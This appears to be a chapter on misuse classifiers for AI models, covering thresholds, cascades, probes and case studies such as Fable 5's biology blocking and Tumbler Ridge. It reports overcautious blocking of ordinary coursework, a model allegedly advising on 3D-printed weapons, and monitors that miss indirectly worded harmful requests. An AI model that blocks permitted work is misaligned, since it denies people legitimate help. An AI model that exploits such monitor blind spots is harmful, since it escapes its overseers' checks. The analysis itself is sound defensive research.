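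A provider that limits its daily number of false flags can ignore the right-hand side of that formula, because it doesn't need to know how common misuse is or how much harm it does. To allow 500 false flags a day among 10 million harmless conversations, it finds the score that only 500 of them exceed. It can estimate that score from ordinary traffic, since almost all of it is harmless, but a threshold based on one day's traffic may produce a different rate of false flags on another day.

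A budget is the natural choice when the limit is practical, such as a review team that can read 500 conversations a day. It also allows fair comparisons between classifiers, which is why the tests of Iris Content Guard and of Reflection AI's probe both allowed 5% false positives. The cost rule is more useful when a provider has several possible responses or polices harms as different as spam and biological weapons. A single budget cannot reflect that a ban needs stronger evidence than a fallback.

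Budgets have two other weaknesses. First, they don't adjust to how common misuse is. If all misuse stopped for a week, a provider with a budget of 0.05% would still interrupt 5,000 harmless conversations a day. If a criminal campaign made misuse ten times as common, the provider's threshold would stay the same, whereas the cost rule would lower it. Second, a budget for all traffic limits only the total number of false flags, so a limit of 0.1% would have allowed the earlier example in which one tenth of the traffic produced more than half of them.

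Choosing a budget also implies a view about how much worse it is to miss a real case than to raise a false flag, even if the provider never states one. A provider whose threshold includes the lowest group in the table accepts 1,999 false flags for one real case, which makes sense only if missing a case is about 2,000 times as bad as a false flag.

### From extra monitoring to a ban

A provider that can choose only between ignoring an account and banning it will make costly mistakes either way. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI lists several responses to accounts that reach its risk levels. The cost ratios in this table are invented to show how the thresholds might rise:

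| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Cost ratio | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional monitoring | Less privacy | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% |
| Stricter refusals | Some legitimate questions go unanswered | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| Invitation to apply for trusted access | Paperwork and proof of identity | 200 to 1 | 0.5% |
| Loss of advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities | Some professional work becomes impossible | 50 to 1 | 2% |
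| Suspension or ban | Loss of the service | 10 to 1 | 9% |

With these ratios, a flag with a 1.8% chance of being correct would justify inviting the user to verify but not removing capabilities. For the group of users whose false-positive rate is ten times higher, a flag has only a 0.2% chance of being correct, which would justify only stricter refusals. OpenAI does not give its real thresholds, and notes that they differ between products and will keep changing.

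OpenAI trained Astra itself to apply a second, more cautious refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for higher-risk accounts. In cybersecurity, this boundary rules out most of the dual-use requests that the standard policy allows. In biology, Astra scored 97.7% for safe responses with the boundary on. OpenAI gives no matching figure for how many harmless requests the model then refuses, so we don't know how much the boundary hinders users wrongly classified as higher-risk.

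The milder responses also let the provider keep gathering evidence. Additional monitoring of an account may raise the estimated probability of misuse above the threshold for a ban or lower it well below any threshold. A ban cuts off this evidence, and a wrongly banned user has to rely on an appeal.

OpenAI calls enforcement against whole accounts "a coarse tool", and it is coarsest for businesses that build products on its models. One business account may carry the traffic of thousands of people, so banning it for one person's misuse would cut off everyone else. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so that it can restrict only the person responsible. A mistake then harms fewer people, so under the cost rule OpenAI needs less evidence to act.

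A provider needs more certainty to name a suspect publicly than to close an account. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described operations that the company had disrupted since December 2025, including cases of biological research. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Anthropic banned the accounts but withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. The scientists had also got around regional access controls, a violation Anthropic could establish without knowing what the research was for.

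### Claude Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set a very low threshold for biology. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they fired in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it went further because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and because models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models of Fable's class outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy uses such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous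 virus. In August, Anthropic added that its assessments had found Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere.

In terms of the cost rule, Anthropic judged C_FN to be enormous. It judged C_FP to be small because Fable's users still got an answer from Opus 4.8, which it considered far better than a refusal. Anthropic also compared the broad block with delaying the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. A delay would have affected everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

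This reasoning leads to a "safety margin" of requests that the provider blocks even though they are probably harmless. For instance, if a missed case is 100,000 times as bad as a needless fallback, a request belongs in the margin even when the chance that it is harmless is 99.99%.

Users objected that the margin took in most of ordinary biology. An outside test from around the time of the launch, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43:

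| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With only 15 questions per subject, the higher block rate for school biology than for virology could be due to chance. But the classifier was almost certainly blocking ordinary coursework. The average of less than 5% of sessions covered all of Fable's users, most of whom were presumably not studying biology, so it was a poor guide to how often a biology student would be blocked.

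The classifier's mistakes also harm some users more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's own apps automatically passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8, whereas developers using the API got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback. In the MMLU test, blocks appeared as errors, and one error could halt a larger automated job. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the over-blocking had become a running joke and that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task over harmless requests.

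Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes further drawbacks of the current system. After a fallback, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again. The classifiers check everything the model reads, so a file or search result can cause a block even if the user typed nothing suspicious. To discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. It does this only in the categories where it considers its false-positive rates lowest, but harmless users whose requests are blocked in those categories are charged too.

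Anthropic wrote detailed exceptions for harmless uses into the rules and asked internal and external experts for comments before it retrained the classifier in August. Biology fallbacks then fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and questions about symptoms, laboratory results and coursework now reach Fable far more often.

The 85% figure does not measure whether the classifier also began to miss more misuse. Suppose 1,000 biology requests used to fall back, 10 of them harmful, and 150 fall back after the update. Those 150 could include all 10 harmful requests or none, and the reduction would be 85% either way. Anthropic checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no detection rate before or after the change.

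Raising the threshold of an unchanged classifier would achieve such a reduction, but it would almost certainly let through some harmful requests too. A better classifier could block fewer harmless requests at the same detection rate. Anthropic describes the update as mainly an improvement in the classifier's ability to tell benign questions from dual-use ones. That is plausible, since the old classifier blocked questions about giraffes, but only detection rates could confirm it.

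The update did little for professional biologists. Fable 5 and its successors, up to Fable 5.2, still block a large share of requests in virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic advises against using them for professional biology research.

For requests about building advanced AI models, Anthropic first used safeguards that users could not see. In an explanation quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the company said that users can probe visible safeguards for weak points, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Hidden ones, it said, can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that hiding them had been "the wrong tradeoff" and made the fallbacks visible. A low false-positive rate is less valuable if the few people wrongly flagged cannot tell that anything has happened and so cannot complain.

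### SecureBio's test of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI made its biology safeguards stricter in September, a month after Anthropic had loosened its own. Public results from SecureBio's BioTIER test show both sides of the trade-off in OpenAI's change. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests designated for refusal, and Astra refused 82.9%, while the share of benign requests allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%.

Astra let through about half as many of the requests it should have refused, but it refused nearly five times as many benign ones. The likelihood ratio of a refusal fell from about 66 to about 18. This ratio often falls when a system becomes stricter, because it starts refusing less clear-cut requests.

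Whether the change was worth it depends on how common dangerous requests are. If 100 out of 100,000 biology requests should be refused, Astra would correctly refuse about 17 more of them than Sol would. It would also wrongly refuse about 3,700 more benign requests, or about 220 for each additional correct refusal. The change is then worthwhile if letting a dangerous request through is more than 220 times as harmful as refusing a benign one. That figure would be only 22 if 1,000 of the requests should be refused, and about 22,000 if only one should be. Even a ratio of 22,000 is defensible for help with a biological weapon, but many of the requests designated for refusal may be much less dangerous.

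OpenAI's own tests of the model without its monitors show a similar pattern. The share of severe biology requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.3% for Sol to 99.8% for Astra, and the share of dual-use requests handled safely rose from 91.1% to 97.0%. Wrongful refusals of benign requests doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a slight regression. The earlier GPT-5.5 had wrongly refused 8.3%. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, OpenAI greatly reduced wrongful refusals but made the model slightly less safe. From Sol to Astra, it accepted a small increase in wrongful refusals for a large improvement in safety.

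SecureBio's percentages don't measure how risky each missed refusal was. A panel of AI models counted an answer as a refusal if it avoided the question thoroughly enough. In its earlier assessment of Sol, SecureBio had noted that non-refusals varied in risk. A vague reply and a detailed laboratory procedure each count as one missed refusal, although C_FN is far higher for the procedure.

### Tumbler Ridge and reports to the police

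Reporting a user to the police can harm an innocent person more than a ban would, but it may prevent far more harm if the danger is real. OpenAI faced this choice in June 2025, when its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The posts included descriptions of scenarios involving gun violence. The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some employees thought the user intended real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

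OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others before making a referral, and decided that the account did not meet that test. On 10 February 2026, a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and injured at least 25. Canadian police identified the account's owner, who also died, as the suspect. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the earlier ban on 21 February.

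In this case, the classifier and the process that brought the flag to human reviewers both worked, but OpenAI's response failed to prevent the attack. The ban did not even keep the user off ChatGPT. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the suspect had used a second account. OpenAI's system for catching people who return after a ban had missed the account, and the company found it only after the suspect's name became public.

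O'Leary also described a looser test for referrals. OpenAI had revised its criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and they now allow for users who may be about to commit violence but never mention a target, method or time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. He dates the work with the experts to "several months ago", so at least part of it came before the attack, although Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* presented the change as a promise made after the shooting. The letter does not mention any review of older bans under the new criteria. Such a review might have identified this account before the attack.

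OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still described the test in nearly the same words, as an "imminent and credible" risk, but the evidence needed to meet it had changed. Trained staff pass a small number of flagged cases to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with the difficult ones. OpenAI also promised Canada that it would give the country's police direct contacts and periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use to detect violence.

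The word "imminent" is hard to reconcile with this case because eight months passed between the ban and the shooting. A reviewer who judged in June 2025 that no attack was imminent may well have been right. A test that would have caught the account has to cover a serious risk of violence at some unknown time, and many more people fit that description.

The main argument for a low threshold is that people may die if the provider misses an attack. People who plan violence have little reason to tell a chatbot whom they will attack and when, so a test that requires such details will miss most of them. The police may also know things that the provider does not, such as whether the person owns guns or has made threats before. A report that looks weak to OpenAI could help them recognize a serious threat. And once OpenAI bans an account, it can no longer see what the user is doing, so a ban without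 a report can leave the user unmonitored.

The argument against reporting users to the police starts from how rare attacks are. O'Leary stressed the privacy of the "vast majority" of users, who use ChatGPT responsibly. Some people write violent fiction, and others describe violent thoughts because they want help with them. A police visit could frighten or even endanger these people, and fear of one might stop others from asking for help. Each false report also takes police time that could go to a more serious case.

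Better judgement by reviewers could be worth much more than a lower threshold for reporting accounts to the police. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, that 5 of the account owners will go on to attack someone, and that the police can prevent one in five of the attacks they hear about in advance. Reporting all 10,000 accounts would prevent one attack a year on average. If reviewers could instead pick out 200 accounts that included 4 of the 5 attackers, reporting only those would prevent 0.8 attacks a year with one fiftieth of the reports.

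The real numbers are not public. The Tumbler Ridge case is known because an attack followed, and there is no count of the accounts with similar conversations whose owners never hurt anyone. The case shows that a missed referral can be terrible, but without that count we can't tell how many false reports a lower threshold would produce. Even the conversations in this case remain in dispute. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

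In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described a media report that ChatGPT had advised the suspect on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. If the media report is correct, the model also failed to refuse. Refusing would have required much less certainty than reporting the suspect to police, since wrongly refusing such advice does little harm.

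A proposed change to the law may alter how providers weigh the two mistakes. *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Sharma has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI. If a new law punished companies for failing to report a threat but not for reporting harmless users, it would raise C_FN for the company, while users would still bear much of C_FP. A company that considered only its own costs would then report more people than the cost rule would justify if it included everyone's costs.

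## How can several classifiers' readings of one conversation be combined?

In the running example, a flag raises the probability of misuse to 1.8%, which may justify a fallback but not a ban. Running a second classifier on the same conversation could change that. Suppose the second classifier catches 80% of misuse and flags 8% of harmless conversations, so a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 10. If it also flags the conversation, the odds of misuse rise from about 1 to 56 to about 10 to 56, a probability of 15%. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.92, or about 0.22, and the probability falls to 0.4%.

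### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the classifiers' errors are independent given the truth. Among misuse conversations, the second classifier must be as likely to fire on those the first one flagged as on those it missed, and the same must hold among harmless conversations. Write A and B for flags from the two classifiers. Under independence,

P(A and B | M) / P(A and B | H) = [P(A | M) / P(A | H)] × [P(B | M) / P(B | H)]

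Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the prior odds in the example are −11.5, the first flag adds 7.5 and the second adds 2.3. The total is −1.7, which converts back to odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 15%. A provider with ten classifiers could add up ten such numbers.

A more general rule applies whether or not the classifiers are independent. The provider multiplies the first classifier's ratio by the second classifier's ratio, calculated only among conversations that the first one flagged. This second ratio can be very different from the one in the second classifier's own test results.

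### Shared weaknesses

The first classifier flags 90 cases of misuse and about 5,000 harmless conversations a day. If errors are independent, the second classifier also fires on 72 of the 90 and on 8% of the 5,000, which is 400. But many of the 5,000 probably come from penetration testers, toxicologists and others whose ordinary work resembles misuse, and a second classifier may well make the same mistake about them. Suppose it fires on 60% of them:

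| Flagged by both classifiers | Independent errors | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 72 | 72 |
| Harmless | 400 | 3,000 |
| Probability of misuse | 15% | 2.3% |

The second flag now has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. A provider that assumed independence and banned users above a 9% probability of misuse would expect about 400 wrongful bans a day but would make 3,000. Testing each classifier separately would not reveal this, because the 5,000 conversations are such a small part of the traffic that the second classifier's overall false-positive rate would still be about 8%.

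The absence of flags is also less reassuring when classifiers miss the same kinds of misuse. The first classifier misses 10 cases of misuse a day. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the second would catch 8 of those cases and miss 2. With shared errors, it might miss 8.

### Four ways to combine two classifiers

The simplest rules are to flag a conversation if either classifier fires, or only if both do. Take two classifiers that each catch 90% of misuse and wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations. In the last column, half of each classifier's errors are ones that the other makes too:

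| Rule | Result | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either fires | Misuse flagged | 99% | 95% |
| | Harmless flagged | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| | Likelihood ratio | 50 | 63 |
| Both fire | Misuse flagged | 81% | 85% |
| | Harmless flagged | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| | Likelihood ratio | 8,100 | 170 |

Flagging a conversation when either classifier flags it catches more misuse but raises more false alarms. Requiring both to flag it does the reverse. The "both" rule helps mainly because two classifiers rarely make the same mistake, so it suffers most when their errors overlap. To bring the "either" rule back to a 1% false-positive rate, the provider must make both thresholds stricter, which gives up some of the extra detection.

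Both rules use only the flags, not the scores. A conversation that falls just short of both thresholds may be more suspicious than one that barely passes the first and scores very low on the second, yet the "either" rule flags only the latter. A weighted average of the two scores avoids this. Developers usually average the log odds, because averaging probabilities treats 0.99 and 0.9999 as nearly equal. The average works well for ranking conversations, but the provider has to recalibrate it before interpreting it as a probability.

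A trained combiner learns the weights from labelled conversations. A common choice is logistic regression, which estimates

log odds of misuse = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the classifiers' log odds and b corrects for prevalence. If both scores are calibrated and their errors are independent, both weights should be 1, which gives the simple sum. If the second classifier is a copy of the first, the weights should add up to 1, so that the same evidence counts only once. Partial overlap usually falls in between. The combiner can learn this without anyone having to identify the shared weakness, but only from examples in which it occurs.

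### Ratios estimated from few cases

Those examples are scarce when real misuse is rare, and small samples can make weak evidence look very strong. *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems* (Flater, 2019), a technical note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a test that gives only one positive result. If that result is correct, the test's estimated likelihood ratio is infinite, but the 95% confidence interval for its precision runs from 3% to 100%, however many negative results the sample contains.

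Flater's practical example is Bogofilter, a spam filter that combines evidence from individual words. With its default settings, a word that has appeared only once, in a spam message, gets a score of 0.992, or odds of about 118 to 1. The filter treats such a word as strong evidence and ignores common words with less extreme scores. It classified a spam message with the subject "urgent buy recommendation" as legitimate because the message contained words like "medical" and "price", which had appeared only once or twice before, in legitimate mail.

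A provider could make the same mistake with a new detector that has caught 9 of 10 known cases and flagged none of 1,000 harmless conversations. The estimated ratio is infinite, so one flag from this detector would outweigh all other evidence. Flater tried a more cautious method, which calculates a range for each ratio and uses the value closest to 1. For this detector, that value is about 150.

However, in a test on 2,893 emails, the cautious method was less accurate than Bogofilter's original formula at almost every threshold. A spam filter combines thousands of words, and discounting all of them may discard too much real evidence. A provider with three or four classifiers would do better to test each one on more cases. Flater also notes that no formula can make up for an insufficient sample, and that "unsure" is a better result than unjustified confidence.

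### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade, which saves the expensive classifier for suspicious cases, could produce the error rates in the running example. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of misuse and passes on 5% of harmless conversations. Of the conversations it receives, the second stage flags 95% of the misuse and 1% of the harmless ones:

| | Misuse | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 |
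| Passed on by the first stage | 95 | about 500,000 |
| Flagged by the second stage | about 90 | about 5,000 |

Overall, the cascade catches about 90% of misuse and flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. The two stages' ratios multiply exactly (19 × 95 is about 1,800) because the second stage's rates refer to conversations that the first stage passed to it.

This is also the weak point of many such calculations, because the harmless conversations that reach the second stage are the ones that resemble misuse. The second stage is therefore likely to have a higher error rate on them than on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them instead of 1%, the cascade would produce 50,000 false flags a day and its precision would fall from 1.8% to 0.2%.

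The second stage never reads the five cases that the first stage misses, so even a perfect second stage could not raise detection above 95%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low. If passing on 10% of harmless conversations raised first-stage detection to 99%, the cascade would catch 94 cases instead of 90. But the second stage would have twice as much to read and, at the same 1% error rate, would raise twice as many false flags.

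Cascades are now standard at large developers. OpenAI sometimes runs the slower reasoning classifier in its cascade in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait for it, according to OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a roundup of research from January 2026, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use cascades that start with an activation probe.

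### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's cascade is the best documented. It replaced a 2025 system that used one classifier for prompts and another for responses. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing costs by 23.7% and refused 0.38% of harmless queries. Both classifiers could also miss exchanges that are clearly harmful only when the prompt and response are read together.

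*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system in three steps. The first was an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the response in batches as the model writes it, with the whole conversation as context. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

The second step was a cascade, in which a model about a third the size of the main classifier read all traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut computation to less than a fifth of what the exchange classifier used. The first-stage model accounted for 77% of the remaining computation because it read everything.

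So the third step was to replace it with an activation probe. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that simple probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. The new probe computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activity across all its layers at every token. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

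The probe was hard to train because each label covered a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. A harmful exchange often begins harmlessly, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score. Anthropic gave most weight to the tokens that the probe rated most likely to be harmful. It also averaged scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. Either change alone reduced missed attacks, and the two together worked best.

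In the final system, the probe reads everything and passes on about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. A simple cascade would then use only the second classifier's score. Anthropic instead averages the two, in log odds:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier works because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from attack tests, their scores agreed less than those of two separate language-model classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. Anthropic had trained all of them on the same kind of data, so the difference probably arises because the probe uses internal activity while the others use text. Anthropic chose the weights that gave the best results on the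 test set itself, which slightly overstates the performance of every combination, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

| System | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
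| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in cost are large and clear. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

The improvement in security is less certain. Anthropic paid outside testers to find a single way to get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted an approach as a serious weakness if it worked on more than five. The testers found only one such weakness in the final system, after about 1,700 hours. But at the rate for the rebuilt 2025 design, 198,000 queries would have revealed only about four, so finding one could be partly luck. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the earlier and later rounds.

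Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old design, made for this study, refused only 0.073% of production queries, so most of the fall happened before Anthropic introduced the cascade or the probe. The final system refused slightly more than the cascade without a probe. The 0.38% figure comes from the original 2025 paper, and the 0.05% figure comes from background testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. On 10 million queries a day, the fall would mean 5,000 refusals instead of 38,000. Both of these figures are flag rates, so they include any correct refusals.

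The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may be refused more often than the overall rate of 0.05%.

### A probe against language models

Combining probes with language models is useful in Anthropic's system because the two have different strengths. The November 2026 test by Alfano and colleagues shows those differences in detail for cyber misuse. They trained their probe on about a million labelled passages from 52,387 conversations. Slightly more than half came from real deployments, and the rest from automated attack simulations and outside vendors.

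Each passage contained one request, action or explanation. A language model labelled it by working through a fixed series of policy questions, following more than one branch when an answer was uncertain. If the branches led to different verdicts, the passage got no label and did not count in training or testing. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the ambiguous cases that a provider would have to handle.

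The researchers compared the probe with three general language models, each of which scored every passage from 0 to 100. They set all thresholds to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set, then applied them to 6,282 new sessions:

| Classifier | Harmful passages caught (1% setting) | Harmful passages caught (5% setting) | Harmful sessions caught (1% setting) | Harmful sessions caught (5% setting) |
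|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 65.0% | 93.1% | 80.2% | 94.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.7% | 72.7% | 64.9% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 36.8% | 60.6% | 73.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.9% | 52.0% | 40.1% | 85.8% |

The probe's advantage at the 5% setting is large for passages but almost disappears for whole sessions. Kimi K3 missed many individual passages, but it usually caught at least one in each harmful session. The probe is therefore much better for stopping the model at the moment it starts to help an attacker, but a language model does nearly as well at identifying sessions to review. DeepSeek's whole-number scores probably explain part of its weak results at the 1% setting. Many sessions had tied scores, and its threshold flagged only 0.5% of harmless test sessions.

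Flagging a session when any passage passes the threshold applies an "either fires" rule to many readings by one classifier. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless sessions, but 5.4% of those sessions had at least one flagged passage.

Language models did better on short, isolated requests. The researchers used 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless ones from a public cybersecurity test. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 34. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and wrongly flagged one of the 750 harmless requests, a ratio of about 430. Flater's warning applies here because a single false flag is consistent with any ratio from about 80 to 17,000, though even 80 is more than twice the probe's ratio.

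These results suggest that a probe and a language model would complement each other in cybersecurity as they do in Anthropic's system. Alfano and colleagues tested them only separately, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

They also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against the model. At the 5% setting, the probe would have reduced the share of attacks that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and one that could adapt to it would probably succeed more often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* supports this expectation, reporting that experts working outside the paid programme got past the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

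### Requests that the model would have answered

A classifier adds little protection if it catches only requests that the model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026) measured this overlap in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*.

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared three versions of each, with the same aim but wording that ranged from indirect to blunt. Google's open model Gemma-4-31B-IT received each version eight times. It gave a harmful answer at least once to 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the plainly worded ones and 340 of the indirect ones. Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests, with each threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. These are the results for the indirect versions:

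| Monitor | Caught when the model refused | Caught when the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| Latent Guard (reads activations) | 66% | 24% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that the model answered. The linear probe caught 43% of the 647 indirect requests overall. About 270 got past both the probe and the model, compared with the about 195 expected if their misses had been independent.

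The gap may exist because the model answered the milder requests and the monitors were right to treat these as less serious. Karne checked 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. For 297 of them, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful when judged against the original request. When Karne grouped the indirect requests by type of harm and pooled the four monitors that read text, the gap appeared in all eight groups, although it was small in some.

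Karne argues that the model and the monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne changed Qwen3Guard's internal activity to resemble its response to blunter wording, without changing the text. Qwen3Guard then flagged 100% of answered requests, up from 26%. A similar change derived only from harmless requests had nearly the same effect, which is evidence that Qwen3Guard was reacting to style and not only to content.

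Adding more monitors helped little. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of the 344 requests. Flagging every request that either it or WildGuard flagged reduced the misses to 108 but raised the false-positive rate to 1.8%. Loosening gpt-oss-safeguard's own threshold to reach the same 1.8% reduced its misses to 116, so most of the improvement came from allowing more false positives. When the pair's combined false-positive rate was held to 1%, the pair missed 163. Averaging the two monitors' rankings reduced this to 133, but averaging beat the best single monitor for only one of 21 pairs. All seven monitors together missed 184.

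Karne blames a shared blind spot, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than expected if their misses were independent. But within this group of 344, the extra overlap was often small. Even with independent misses, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard together would have missed 149 at the 1% limit, barely fewer than the best monitor alone. The stricter thresholds needed to stay within the limit seem to explain most of that pair's disappointing result. The shared weakness shows up mainly in how poorly each monitor did on this group on its own.

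All seven monitors read only the request. A classifier that also reads the response, as Anthropic's does, might catch a harmful answer even if the user asked for it politely. The tests also used only single requests in English. The gap was smaller with a second model, Qwen3-32B. Its four text monitors caught refused indirect requests 1.0 to 3.4 times as often as answered ones, compared with 1.1 to 6.4 times for Gemma.

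### Thresholds on a different sample

Karne also tested the thresholds on harmless prompts from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the new prompts, depending on the monitor. Resetting them to flag 1% of the new prompts made the monitors miss many more of the 344 requests. Qwen3Guard, for example, missed 330 instead of 245.

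A classifier's flag rate can also fall on new traffic. Anthropic set its exchange classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, but the classifier refused only 0.038% of production queries. The cyber probe's 5% setting flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions in one outside collection, but about 19% of the harmless sessions from a vendor that specialises in attack testing. Each classifier's rate may shift by a different amount, so a provider that combines classifiers has to measure the combined rate on its own traffic.

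### Making errors less alike

Large providers nevertheless rely on several layers of safeguards. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, which leaves 8.5% for the other layers to catch. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of all requests. If its errors are independent of the model's, 1.7% of requests get past both the model and the monitor. If the monitor instead catches 84% of the requests that the model refuses but only 42% of those it answers, it still catches 80% overall, but 4.9% get past both.

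Providers can reduce this overlap by giving each layer different information. Anthropic's probe and text classifier made different mistakes even though they were trained on similar data. A first stage that checks only the topic, as OpenAI's does, may also fail in different ways from a second stage that judges whether the request is harmful. Training safeguards separately, on different examples and with different labels, could also help. But Karne's monitors came from several developers and still had the same weakness, so separate training doesn't guarantee that safeguards will make different mistakes.

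Targeted training can also reduce a known weakness. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three styles of wording. On held-out requests, it then caught 89% of the indirectly worded harmful requests that the model answered, up from 24%, and flagged only 1.1% of the indirectly worded harmless ones. When Karne varied the wording of only the harmful training requests, the classifier caught 98% but flagged 16% of the indirectly worded harmless requests, because it had learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm.

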